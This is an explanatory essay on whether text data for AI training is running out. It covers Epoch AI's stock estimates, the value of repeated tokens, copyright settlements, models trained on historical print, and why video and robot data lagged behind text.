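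Each of these numbers is uncertain, especially the first, which could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion pages. With this uncertainty included, the middle estimate becomes 510 trillion tokens, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Epoch AI adjusts this raw stock in two ways to estimate the usable stock. It keeps only 10% to 40% of the text, because much of the web is not worth training on. It then multiplies the stock by three to five, because a model can train on the same text more than once. For example, if a fifth of the text is good enough and repetition triples its value, the usable stock is 510 × 0.2 × 3, or about 300 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's headline estimate is also about 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

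To estimate when developers would use the whole stock of text, they assumed that the largest datasets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024. If datasets kept growing 2.4-fold a year, they would reach about 330 trillion tokens in 2028. They combined this trend with a projection based on the supply of computing power, and forecast a date between 2026 and 2032. The date would be earlier if developers "overtrain", which means giving a small model more text than is efficient for training because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. Fivefold overtraining moves the date to 2027, and hundredfold overtraining moves it to 2025.

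An earlier version of the forecast had already failed. In 2022 the same group estimated that there were about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and expected them to run out by 2024, but that year Meta trained a model on 15 trillion. The group had assumed that good text meant roughly equal parts web pages and curated material such as books and papers. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could do better than curated collections, and that repeating text in training did little harm.

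Late 2026 falls inside the forecast window, but published figures can't show whether the stock is nearly used up. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, among the largest totals any developer has disclosed, are 12% of 300 trillion. But the 300 trillion includes repeats. The example above has only about 100 trillion different tokens of good text, and a dataset of Qwen3's size would be more than a third of that. The leading American companies keep their totals secret. Outside guesses range from tens to hundreds of trillions, and at the top of that range the stock would be nearly gone.

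The supply of text will not catch up with demand by itself. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that web text grows by about 3% each year, while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold each year. Private text could add more, since social media platforms and messaging apps each hold roughly a quadrillion tokens. But Villalobos and colleagues doubt that anyone could use much of it, because training on people's messages would be a grave breach of privacy and the text is split among rival companies.

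The judgement of quality is the weakest part of the estimate. One of the studies behind the estimate got its best results from a tenth of the text in Common Crawl, and found that repeating that tenth worked at least as well as adding the rest. If developers want only text that good, the true figure is towards the bottom of Epoch's interval.

### Reading the same text again

Repetition accounts for most of the difference between 100 trillion and 300 trillion. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to about four passes through a dataset were almost as good as the same amount of new text, but the benefit shrank after that. Their formula implied that further passes might add nothing but would not do harm.

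Later experiments found that repeated passes over the same text can do harm. Kim and colleagues trained a model with 300 million weights on only 200 million tokens. Its loss on new text fell over the first passes and then rose, because the model had begun to overfit, memorising its training data at the expense of patterns that apply to other text.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value directly. Suppose that a model reads a billion tokens twice and ends up as good as one that has read 1.9 billion different tokens once. The second pass then added the equivalent of 0.9 billion new tokens, so each repeated token was worth 0.9 of a new one. In their experiments, the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02. The average value of repeated tokens fell to one half after a number of passes given by

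passes ≈ 2.7 × (training tokens per weight)^0.24

Llama 3.1 405B had about 38 training tokens per weight, and at that ratio the formula gives six or seven passes. This is a long extrapolation, because the largest model used to derive the formula had 361 million weights. Order also matters, since repeating each portion of the data several times before moving to the next was much worse than going through the whole dataset each time.

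These results make the multiplier of three to five look reasonable, but developers can only use it once. Better training methods might stretch the text further. Kim and colleagues reduced overfitting by using up to 30 times the usual weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimate that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to match the combined method, even with unlimited computation. When they continued training an existing model on mathematics, their method did better with 4 billion tokens than ordinary training did with 73 billion.

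All of this takes extra computation, which developers had little reason to use while new text was free. How much text they used before 2025 is therefore a poor guide to how much they needed.

### Why it cost so little

Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people hired to write text, each typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day, would produce about 70 trillion words in a year. Their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars. Producing Llama 3.1's training data in a year would take about 1.8 million of these typists, and they would need to know subjects as varied as medicine, Portuguese and motorcycle repair.

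AI developers didn't have to hire writers because people had already written the text for their own reasons. They wanted to sell something, win an argument, get a job, help a stranger fix a printer or tell other fans what should have happened in the last book. Publishers, advertisers, universities and the writers themselves had already paid for the writing and for putting it into a form that a computer could copy, so the developers didn't have to.

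Copying the text also cost almost nothing. Since 1994, websites have been able to use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, programs that download pages automatically, to stay away from certain pages. Compliance is voluntary, and most sites allowed crawlers because search engines sent them readers. Common Crawl collected pages under this arrangement for years before anyone trained a large language model.

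The low price mattered most early on, when nobody knew whether the idea would work. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on free books at little cost. If it had needed to license the books, it would have had to justify the expense before it had results.

### The bill arrives

Once the text was clearly valuable, its owners began to object. American courts have so far ruled both for and against developers. In February 2025, a judge ruled that Ross Intelligence had no right to train a legal search tool on the copyrighted notes of its competitor Thomson Reuters, though the tool was not a language model. In June, Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, which the law permits without the owner's consent, and that Anthropic could also scan books it had bought. But he held that it had no right to build a permanent library from more than seven million pirated copies. Two days later,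 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case because the authors had not shown that Meta's models damaged the market for their books. He added that such training would be illegal in many other cases. In Germany, a Munich court ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics.

In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claim over pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 titles. A book of 100,000 words has about 125,000 tokens, so that is 2.4 cents a token. At that price, Llama 3.1's training data would have cost about $370 billion. The settlement was for piracy and does not set a market rate, but voluntary deals for books have not been cheaper. In 2024, HarperCollins asked authors to let an AI company license their books for three years at $5,000 a title, or 4 cents a token. A typical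 web page would surely sell for far less, but the buyer would have to find its owner and agree on a price.

Other owners have sold bulk access to their text. According to press reports, Google agreed in 2024 to pay Reddit about $60 million a year, and OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp more than $250 million over five years. These sums are small for companies that spend billions on chips, but a university or a new company could not pay them.

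Websites have also started to block crawlers. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues examined the sites behind C4, a widely used dataset made from Common Crawl. Within a year, new robots.txt rules had put about 5% of C4's text off limits to AI crawlers, and more than 28% of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources. In July 2025 Cloudflare, whose network serves about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and testing a system that charges crawlers for each page.

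Owners asked for payment too late to change this history. Developers already had copies of the older web, and the success of GPT-3 and its successors had made the value of those copies clear. A company starting today would pay more for the same text, especially anything recent.

### The internet or the transformer?

In the 2025 essay *The Only Important Technology Is the Internet*, former OpenAI researcher Kevin Lu credits the internet for AI's progress, rather than inventions such as the transformer, which histories of AI usually credit. Lu thinks other kinds of network could have done the transformer's job, and argues that the internet suited next-token prediction because its text was abundant and diverse, ranged gradually from easy to hard, and covered things people care about.

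Web text also ranges widely in difficulty. It includes children's questions about fractions, homework forums, lecture notes and research papers, so there is always something slightly harder than what a model can already predict. Prakash and Buvanesh found that reinforcement learning also needs easier tasks to start from, but someone has to supply those. Developers didn't have to sort web text by difficulty, because a model can learn common, simple patterns first whatever order the pages come in.

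Internet text was nearly free because people wrote, without being asked, about what mattered to them. Their choice of subjects is also why a model that has learned to predict their writing is useful to other people. A computer can generate unlimited text about random sequences of coloured blocks, and that text would be free and easy to grade, but few people would want a model that had mastered it.

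Lu is probably right that the transformer was replaceable, but Google's 2007 word-count tables show that internet text still had to be combined with some network that could generalise. Lu's essay also leaves open whether the web's text was special or only easy to get. People wrote a great deal before the web, and several groups have now trained models on that earlier writing.

### Models that stop at 1930

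The largest of these is talkie, a model with 13 billion weights that Nick Levine, Duvenaud and Radford describe in *Introducing talkie* (2026). They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin", an identical network, on web pages, using the same amount of computation.

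The twins roughly matched each other on basic language understanding and on tests with numbers. The old-text model was clearly behind on knowledge, but about half the gap disappeared when the researchers removed questions that nobody in 1930 could have answered. They suspect the rest comes from transcription errors and the different mix of subjects.

Transcription is a serious handicap. All of talkie's training text came from scans of printed pages, and the software that turns scans into text makes many mistakes. In a controlled experiment, a model trained on raw scans of old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on copies typed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

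The researchers also tested their old-text models on programming, which did not exist in 1930. They showed the models a few short Python functions and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved far fewer problems than web-trained models did, and every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to an example. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet. Talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. The edit is tiny, but it suggests that the model had some notion of undoing an operation and could apply it in a language that was not in its training text.

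*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar model, TypewriterLM, trained with a stricter cutoff. The paper also compares several models on the same multiple-choice questions. The table shows each model's scores on school science and on choosing a sensible continuation for a short passage. Random guessing would score about 25% on either type.

| Model | Training text | Weights | Tokens of text | School science | Continuations |
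|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Chatterbox | British, 1837–1899 | 0.34 billion | 2.9 billion | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 43.3% | 36.1% |
| talkie | Before 1931 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 55.8% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 | Web, to 2019 | 1.5 billion | About 10 billion | 50.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Mostly web, to 2025 | 4 billion | About 36 trillion | 77.4% | 65.9% |

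Among the models trained on old text, scores rise with the amount of text and the size of the model. But GPT-2 beat TypewriterLM with about a fifth of the text and weights. Some of its advantage comes from the test questions, which modern people wrote about modern subjects, and some from cleaner text. Lu's other properties may also explain part of it. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from one collection of Harvard library books, which covers a narrower range of writing than the web pages OpenAI collected for GPT-2 from Reddit users' recommendations.

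Models trained on relatively little text perform poorly. Willison (2026) calls one such model weak in *Mr. Chatterbox is a (weak) Victorian-era ethically trained model*. It learned from 28,035 books, which is more than anyone could read in a lifetime but far too few for general capability with current methods.

So a developer without the web could have reached roughly GPT-2's level from old print alone, and perhaps gone well beyond it. Talkie's developers estimate that they can collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, and they expect this to be enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. However, some modern text has slipped into their data, and Talkie's output shows a little knowledge of the United Nations.

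Newer books would add much more. Google estimated in 2010 that there were about 130 million different books in the world. At 100,000 words each, they would hold about 16 trillion tokens, slightly more than Llama 3.1's training data. The Internet Archive has put the cost of scanning at around 10 cents a page, so scanning them all, at 300 pages each, would cost about $4 billion, not counting payments to authors. A government could have afforded that, but it is hard to imagine one spending that much on GPT-1 in 2018. Libraries and companies made many of the existing scans to put online, so those depended on the internet too.

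Without the web, most languages would have had less text than English. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) assembled a corpus of 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, only slightly more than Mr. Chatterbox was trained on. The web was therefore the cheap and quick way to get enough text. It may have been the only practical way for many languages, but it looks less like a strict requirement for English.

### What a child needs

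People become generally capable with far less text than any of these models. Since 2023, the BabyLM Challenge has invited researchers to train the best model they can on no more than 100 million words, about as many as a child hears by age 12. A smaller track allows 10 million. Much of the official training text is transcribed speech, children's books and simple prose.

The entries have done surprisingly well on grammar. The winners of the first challenge outscored models trained on trillions of words on some of its tests, including picking the grammatical sentence from a pair. They did this partly by training on the same text hundreds of times, though in 2025 the organisers limited entries to ten passes. Entries have done worse on knowledge of the world. The 2024 winner was right only about 58% of the time on a test of basic knowledge about objects, places and people, where guessing gives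 50%. A small library is apparently enough for even a neural network to learn how English works, but with current methods it is not enough to learn much about the world.

Patel (2026, *The data black hole at the center of AI*) argues that this gap between people and models is enormous and has hardly narrowed. A person who hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in around 200 million tokens by adulthood. Llama 3.1 was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, about 80,000 times as many, and Patel thinks the ratio approaches a million to 1 for the newest models.

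Patel considers explanations that would make people look less exceptional. One is that evolution might have done the equivalent of pretraining, but the human genome holds only about 3 gigabytes, of which 1% or 2% codes for proteins, while a leading model's weights take up terabytes. Patel thinks evolution more likely supplied a good learning method than the knowledge itself. Another is that people also see and hear things that are not words, but people born blind or deaf miss much of this and are no less intelligent.

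The third explanation is that the brain is simply bigger. It has about 100 trillion connections, and larger models do need less text to reach a given loss. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula shows how much this could help:

loss = E + A/(weights)^0.34 + B/(tokens)^0.28

E is the loss that no model can remove, and A and B are constants. When model size and the amount of text are best balanced, the middle term is 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, times as large as the last one. An infinitely large model would have no middle term, so its last term could be 1.82 times as large for the same total loss. The model could then use fewer tokens by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. That leaves nearly all of the gap unexplained. The better training methods that Kim and colleagues found would reduce it by at most another factor of five or so.

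The ratio exaggerates the difference in one way, because models learn more than a person does. No adult who has encountered 200 million tokens can discuss tax law in forty languages, and much of a model's training goes to facts that any one person never needs. But Patel points out that models also need a great many examples to learn a single new skill after pretraining, while a person with a general education does not.

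Human learning shows that general capability doesn't inherently require trillions of tokens. The 200 million tokens a person encounters would fill about 1,600 novels, which any town library could have supplied long before the web. Neural networks need an internet's worth of text because of the way they learn. The web provided enough text for developers to succeed even with a method that wastes most of it.

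## Why did video not come first, though there is more of it?

Children hear far fewer words than a language model is trained on, but they spend their waking hours watching the world. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who built one of the first neural networks that could recognise images well, thinks this is how they learn so much.

His best-known argument is a calculation, and Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, reproduces an early version. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and each eye sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. At 10 bytes per fibre per second, the total is

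16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

LeCun estimated that the largest language models were trained on a little over 10¹³ bytes of text, and concluded that the child had seen 50 times as much data. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports a later version, in which he put both the child's visual data and all the text on the internet at about 10¹⁴ bytes. The child's total had fallen tenfold, which is what a rate of one byte per optic nerve fibre per second would give. The size of the child's advantage therefore depends on a guess about how much data each fibre carries.

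LeCun's main argument, which doesn't depend on the factor of 50, is that AI must learn to predict the physical world before it can reach human-level intelligence, and that text carries too little information about that world. Children learn about gravity, motion and solid objects without labels and almost entirely without words. As further evidence, he cites tasks AI still can't do, such as housework or driving everywhere a person can. *Video as the Language of Embodied Intelligence* (Chen, 2025) similarly argues for building robots' models on video, because language models that can also see often fail at tasks as basic as estimating a distance.

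Using the four-year-old to explain how general ability arises has two problems. First, Patel's point about people born blind applies here too, since they miss all of this data and are no less intelligent. Second, 16,000 hours of video is not much. People upload more than 500 hours to YouTube every minute, so about 32 minutes of uploads equal everything a four-year-old has seen. If general ability depended on the amount of visual data, developers could have matched a child long ago.

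LeCun would probably agree, because his own research is about how to learn from video. His approach is called JEPA, short for joint embedding predictive architecture. Training hides part of a video. A network called the encoder turns the visible part into a list of numbers that summarises it, and a second network, the predictor, uses that list to predict the summary of the hidden part:

loss = distance between predictor(encoder(visible part)) and encoder(hidden part)

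If a bottle falls in the hidden part, the summary can record that it breaks and leave out where each drop lands, so failing to predict the drops doesn't increase the loss. But the encoder could also bring the loss to zero by giving every video the same summary. To prevent this, researchers usually compute the summary of the hidden part with a slowly updated copy of the encoder.

LeCun left Meta after the company put its effort into catching up on language models, and founded AMI Labs in Paris with a reported $1 billion. AMI builds world models, which predict how a scene will change. LeCun said on a podcast that a world model should let an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions", according to Fortune's *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026). He expects the first uses to be industrial, such as controlling factories and engines.

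The early success of text doesn't refute any of this, because LeCun agrees that words are easier to predict than video, and his claim is about what language models will never be able to do.

### How much video is there?

Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, says that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video. To compare video with text, Epoch AI assumes that one second of video is worth about 30 tokens of text. Together these figures give

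35,000 years × 31.6 million seconds × 30 tokens ≈ 33 trillion tokens

This is slightly less than Qwen3's training data and about a fifteenth of the 510 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web.

Goldberg gives no source for the 35,000 years, and the figure is probably much too low. At 500 hours a minute, people add 30,000 years of video to YouTube every year. The research firm Omdia estimates that the site held 280,000 years of video at the end of 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *youtube expected to reach 30 billion videos by early 2026* (2026). That would be about 265 trillion tokens.

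Even with Omdia's figure, whether YouTube holds more than the written web depends on the unit of measurement. The table assumes that people read 250 words a minute without stopping, and that video takes about 83 kilobytes a second, the very poor quality in Rothschild's example.

| Unit | Text on the indexed web | YouTube | Which is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes | 1.75 million gigabytes | About 740 million gigabytes | Video, about 420 times |
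| Time to read or watch | 3.1 million years | 280,000 years | Text, 11 times |
| Text-equivalent tokens | 510 trillion | 265 trillion | Text, about twice |

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that all online video amounts to 1,350 trillion tokens, assuming that YouTube's share of video equals its 7% share of internet traffic. That total fits a rate of 10 tokens per second of video, but they state a rate of 30, which would give about 4,050 trillion. Depending on the rate, there is about three to eight times as much video as text.

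The rate of 30 tokens per second is very uncertain. One study estimated that an image contains at least as much information as three tokens of text, while networks that process images often use hundreds of tokens for each. Villalobos and colleagues took the geometric mean of these extremes and counted each second of video as one new image. YouTube would be worth about 27 trillion tokens if the true rate were 3, and about 2,650 trillion if it were 300.

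Most of the useful information in videos might be in the speech, which provides at most four or five tokens a second. At four tokens a second, all of YouTube would hold about 35 trillion tokens of speech, even if somebody were talking the whole time. Developers can transcribe speech and train a language model on the text. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that OpenAI had done this for GPT-4 with more than a million hours of YouTube videos.

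Video is also harder to collect than text. There is no archive of online video comparable to Common Crawl, and a crawler would need hundreds of times as much storage. Zheng, Keeney and colleagues (2026), who take random samples of YouTube and TikTok for research, report in *TubeStats and TokStats* that YouTube increasingly slows or blocks automated requests. They think this is partly a response to companies that collect videos to train AI. Google doesn't have this problem because it owns YouTube, which Omdia describes as the backbone of Gemini's video training data.

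There is probably more video than text in total, but not enough more to make up for video's much lower value per second. A shortage of video didn't hold developers back either, since they had far more than they could afford to process.

### Why is the next frame harder to predict than the next word?

When a camera turns to show the rest of a room, the earlier frames don't determine what will appear. LeCun points out that a model trained to predict every pixel produces a blur when the outcome is uncertain in this way. Suppose a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), and the loss is the square of the error. A model that guesses black has an average loss of 0.5, because it is completely wrong half the time. A model that guesses grey (0.5) is never exactly right, but its loss is always 0.25, so training favours grey.

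A language model avoids this because it can give "black" and "white" a probability of one half each instead of choosing a word halfway between them. Nobody can list every possible video frame the way they can list words, but a model can predict a frame one pixel at a time. OpenAI tried predicting pixels in 2020 with Image GPT, which used the same kind of network as GPT-2 on still images of at most 64 by 64 pixels. The network learned to represent objects well enough to help classify photographs. But training the main version took about 2,500 chip-days, while a rival method that did not predict pixels needed about 70 for similar results.

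Diffusion models have since largely solved the problem of blur. Their training mixes a real image with random noise:

mixture = (1 − *t*) × noise + *t* × image

Here *t* is a number between 0 and 1. The network receives the mixture and learns which direction leads from the noise to the image. To generate a frame, it starts from pure noise and moves in that direction in small steps. Different noise leads to a different sharp frame, so the network can show a bottle breaking in many ways without averaging them. It still has to learn to produce details that don't matter, which is why LeCun prefers to predict summaries.

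Video is also highly repetitive. Self-supervised learning works only when one part of the data helps predict another, so LeCun considers this repetition an advantage. But the previous frame mostly helps a model predict that things will stay where they are. The model can get a low loss from this alone, and learning why a person in the scene is about to stand up would lower the loss only slightly more.

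The computation needed to process all these frames was probably the biggest practical obstacle in 2020. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, shrink each frame to 224 by 224 pixels. When they train on pixels directly, they cut the frame into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes 256 tokens. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at once, which is about 1,600 words of text but only eight such frames, or a third of a second of film at the normal 24 frames a second.

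Tong and colleagues use only one frame per second, which leaves out most movement. Even at that rate, Omdia's figure of 280,000 years of YouTube video would come to about 2,300 trillion tokens. Training a model the size of GPT-3 on all of them once would take about 7,500 times as much computation as training GPT-3 did.

Video also doesn't record everything that caused what it shows. The 2025 survey *Towards Generalist Robot Learning from Internet Video* lists missing action labels as a basic difficulty. For example, a film of someone driving doesn't show how far they pressed the pedal. It also doesn't record the driver's reasons, which Levine considers the most important thing that text provides.

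### Filling in the missing actions

In 2022, OpenAI got around the lack of action labels with a project called Video PreTraining (VPT). It paid people to play Minecraft for about 2,000 hours, recorded their key presses and mouse movements, and used the recordings to train a network to infer a player's action at each moment from the frames before and after it. This is much easier than predicting what a player will do next. If a block breaks, for example, the player was almost certainly holding down the attack button.

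The network then labelled about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet, and OpenAI trained a second network to predict the players' actions from earlier frames alone. The second network learned to cut down trees and make a crafting table, which takes a skilled player about 50 seconds and 1,000 actions. After reinforcement learning, it made a diamond pickaxe, which takes skilled players more than 20 minutes, in 2.5% of ten-minute games. A network that started from random weights got almost no reward with the same reinforcement learning.

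This is much like what pretraining on text does for a language model, and words played only a small part in it. OpenAI used keywords to find the videos and an image network trained on captioned images to help filter out unsuitable frames. But the model's abilities were limited to Minecraft.

DeepMind's first Genie model, from 2024, learned without any recorded actions. DeepMind trained it on 30,000 hours of platform game videos and made it describe the change from each frame to the next with one of just eight codes. The codes came to stand for consistent actions, such as moving right or jumping, so a person could use them to play in the scenes Genie generated.

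These two projects show that the problem of missing actions can be solved, at least in games, where a few buttons control everything, but neither method recovers a player's reasons for acting.

### What can a model learn by watching alone?

Meta's V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, is the most direct test of LeCun's approach. Meta trained an encoder with a billion weights on more than a million hours of online video, without captions, to predict summaries of hidden parts of the videos. Meta then added a small classifier trained on labelled clips, and the system correctly identified 77.3% of actions in a test where movement matters more than objects, such as telling whether something is being pushed left or right. The model could also help plan a robot arm's movements.

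V-JEPA 2 could not answer questions about a video by itself, so Meta connected it to a language model with about 8 billion weights and trained the combination on questions and answers. The combined model did well for its size, but its results don't show how much V-JEPA 2 could have reasoned on its own.

Tests of surprise are fairer to a model without language. Researchers show the model two similar clips, one of which shows something physically impossible, such as a ball vanishing behind a screen. If the model has learned how objects behave, its prediction error should be larger for the impossible clip. In 2025 Garrido and colleagues at Meta found that an earlier V-JEPA model picked out the impossible clip 98% of the time on one such test, while models that predicted pixels did little better than chance. On IntPhys 2, a harder test that Meta released later that year, most models scored close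 to chance and people were nearly perfect.

The ability to detect that a ball should not vanish is a small step towards the kind of video system Rothschild said would refute his claim about language. It is also the strongest evidence so far for LeCun's view.

V-JEPA 2 was also a small experiment by the standards of language models. Its million hours of training video are about 0.04% of what Omdia estimates YouTube holds. At Epoch AI's rate of 30 tokens a second, that is about 108 billion tokens, roughly a third of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. V-JEPA 2 is closer in number of weights to GPT-2 than to GPT-3, and GPT-2 did not have much general ability either. Nobody has published the result of training a model on video alone with the resources that developers now use for text, so V-JEPA 2's lack of general ability is weaker evidence against learning from video than it seems.

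### The video models that seem to reason

In 2024, Yang and colleagues described video generation as still largely limited to entertainment. In September 2025, Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* that video models were beginning to do for vision what GPT-3 had done for language. They gave Google's Veo 3 a still image and a written instruction, and it generated an eight-second video. They collected more than 18,000 of these videos, covering 62 kinds of task that Google had not specifically trained the model to do, including outlining objects, using tools and completing patterns.

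In one test, video models had to turn a picture of a maze into a video of a path through it. On five-by-five mazes, Veo 3 produced at least one correct video in ten attempts 78% of the time, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2. That is fast progress on a task that depends on planning, though allowing ten attempts is generous.

Veo 3 relied heavily on language, however. Google trained it on videos with detailed captions written by Gemini models, and a language model also rewrites the user's instruction before the video model receives it. Wiedemer and colleagues suspected that this language model was responsible for some of the successes, such as solving a sudoku. They found that Gemini could not reliably solve the mazes from the image alone, so the video model probably contributed something of its own. Even so, Veo 3 was trained with language, and it arrived five years after GPT-3.

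The same is true of Genie 3, which DeepMind announced in August 2025. A user types a description of a place and can then move around in it, while the model generates 24 frames a second in response to the controls. The scene stays consistent for a few minutes. DeepMind has not published how it trained Genie 3, but a model that turns descriptions into places must have learned from some pairing of words with images. Fei-Fei Li, who led the work on ImageNet and now runs a company that builds world models, told investors and researchers in a 2026 essay not to confuse different kinds of world model. A model that aims mainly at realistic pictures may draw a beautiful flame that no real fire could produce, and Fortune reports that Li thinks such models can't be trusted to teach robots much.

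### Text and video from the start

Most systems that combine video with text start from a trained language model, so it is hard to tell which abilities came from the video. Tong and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, avoided this problem by starting from random weights and training on both video and text. Their standard model uses 1.5 billion weights for each token. It learns text by next-token prediction and images by a form of diffusion.

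In their main comparison, Tong and colleagues trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text, and another on the same amount of text plus about 520 billion tokens of video without captions. The second model was only slightly better at predicting the text of ordinary web pages, and slightly worse on a different collection of writing. They emphasise that the video did no real harm, but it did not noticeably help with language either. If watching the world taught a model much of what lies behind people's writing, the second model should have been clearly better at predicting text.

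Text helped more with images. When the researchers kept the amount of visual data fixed and added text, the model became better at generating images. Some of this improvement is unsurprising, because one of the tests checks whether an image matches a written description. The model's loss on images also fell, but that test used captioned images too.

The model did learn useful things from video. The researchers trained it to predict what a robot would see after a given movement, then used the predictions to plan a route. A model trained on 50 billion tokens of robot navigation and 50 billion of ordinary video planned better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of navigation alone. In another experiment, training data with just 1% navigation was enough for competitive results. This supports LeCun, one of the paper's senior authors, because what the model learned from ordinary video about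 how scenes change helped it plan routes.

Tong and colleagues also found that as computation *C* increases, the best amount of text grows in proportion to *C*^0.53 and the best amount of visual data in proportion to *C*^0.63. With 100 times the computation, a developer should use about 11 times as much text but 18 times as much visual data. They calculate that going from a billion weights to a trillion would increase the need for visual data, relative to text, 51-fold. This calculation extrapolates far beyond small experiments, and the gap between the exponents is half as large for a network that uses only some of its weights for each token. The results still suggest that learning from images requires more data, relative to text, just as models become large enough to be generally capable.

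Text influenced even the training on video without captions. A separate network called SigLIP 2 converted each frame into tokens before the model received it. Google had trained SigLIP 2 on images with captions, so it had already learned to pick out the things people mention. Training on raw pixels instead gave fairly similar results on questions about images, so the captions may not have been essential. But the models had also been trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of text, and they needed images paired with text to become good at describing or generating pictures.

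The experiments suggest that, at a size where a model can already learn a good deal from text, training on video adds skill with images and movement but leaves its other abilities almost unchanged. They can't rule out that a much larger model would learn general reasoning from video, or that a model would do so if it were trained on more than one frame a second.

### Learning a rule from a demonstration

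Once a model is capable, it can learn from video much more easily. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ICLWorld* by giving six current models tasks with arbitrary rules, such as rewriting a message in a particular mix of capital and small letters. The model either read the rule or watched a video of someone following it. The goal did not reveal the rule, and the three models tested without it succeeded at most 8% of the time.

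On 110 computer tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 81.8% of the time whether the instructions were text or video. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 75.5% of the time with text and 77.3% with video. The four weaker models all did better with text, by 6.1 percentage points on average. They could often repeat a demonstration in the situation shown in the video, but did much worse when the details changed, which suggests that they had copied the actions without learning the rule.

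The results show that the best models can now extract a rule from video as well as from a written explanation. But the test covers only learning within a prompt, and all six models had already learned from enormous amounts of text, so the results don't show whether video could have replaced text in pretraining.

Liu and colleagues also had the models control a simulated two-armed robot. On a subset of these tasks, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 98% of questions about the demonstrated rule but completed only about 20% of the tasks. This result fits LeCun's complaint about language models well, because the model could tell what the person in the video was doing but usually could not make the robot do it.

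## Why could robots not supply the data?

To learn by prediction, a robot needs recordings that pair camera images with motor commands. Potter gives the example of a person steering two robot arms to pour water from a pitcher into a glass. At each moment, the images and the angles of the joints are the question, and the next movement is the answer. The simplest loss is

loss = average of (predicted movement − recorded movement)²

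If the person turned the wrist by 3 degrees and the model predicted 2, the squared error for that joint is 1. Training to minimize this error pushes the model toward the average of the possible movements, just as it leads an image model to guess grey for an uncertain pixel. If people reach around a cup on the left half the time and on the right half the time, the average path goes straight into the cup. Many newer robot models therefore generate movements using a form of diffusion.

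Ordinary video doesn't record motor commands, and until recently hardly anyone had a reason to save them. People write and film for other people, who have no use for a list of joint angles. Thousands of factory robots work around the clock, but Goldberg notes that their owners save little of the data, partly because most of it would show the same weld again and again.

A household robot that can't do housework has no buyers, so it never collects the data it needs to become useful. Cars, by contrast, were useful long before they could drive themselves, so millions of people drove them every day and generated data for self-driving systems, as Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) points out.

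OpenAI gave up on robots because it had too little data to train them. In July 2021, a year after GPT-3's release, VentureBeat reported that the company had disbanded its robotics team, which had trained the robotic hand with the same software as OpenAI Five. Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who led the team, said on a podcast that OpenAI made enormous progress wherever it had data, and that the lack of data had held robotics back.

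### The 100,000-year gap

Goldberg's 2025 essay gives the best-known estimate of the shortage. It relies on a calculation by Kevin Black of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, who worked out how long a person would need to read and view the text and images used to train a large model. The answer was about 100,000 years. Text alone gives a similar figure. Llama 3.1's 15.6 trillion tokens are about 12.5 trillion words, so at 250 words a minute without a break, reading them would take

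12.5 trillion words ÷ 250 words a minute ÷ 525,600 minutes a year ≈ 95,000 years

The largest teleoperated dataset that Goldberg knew of held about one year of robot movement and had taken a little under a year to collect. At that rate, collecting as much data as ChatGPT was trained on would take 100,000 years. Goldberg expects it to take less time, since the figure assumes that collection never speeds up, but each way of speeding it up has a flaw.

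Teleoperation gives the most accurate data, because it records movements the robot can make. It is also slow and expensive, since every hour of data takes an hour of a robot's time and an hour of a person's. The operator usually can't feel what the robot is touching, which makes delicate work clumsy. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are usable.

A simulator can produce motor commands and matching images in any quantity. Goldberg says that this works well for robots that fly, walk or even do backflips, but is notoriously unreliable for handling objects. Friction shows why. Suppose that a robot holds a glass weighing 3 newtons between two fingers. The most weight that friction can support is

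2 × friction coefficient × force of each finger

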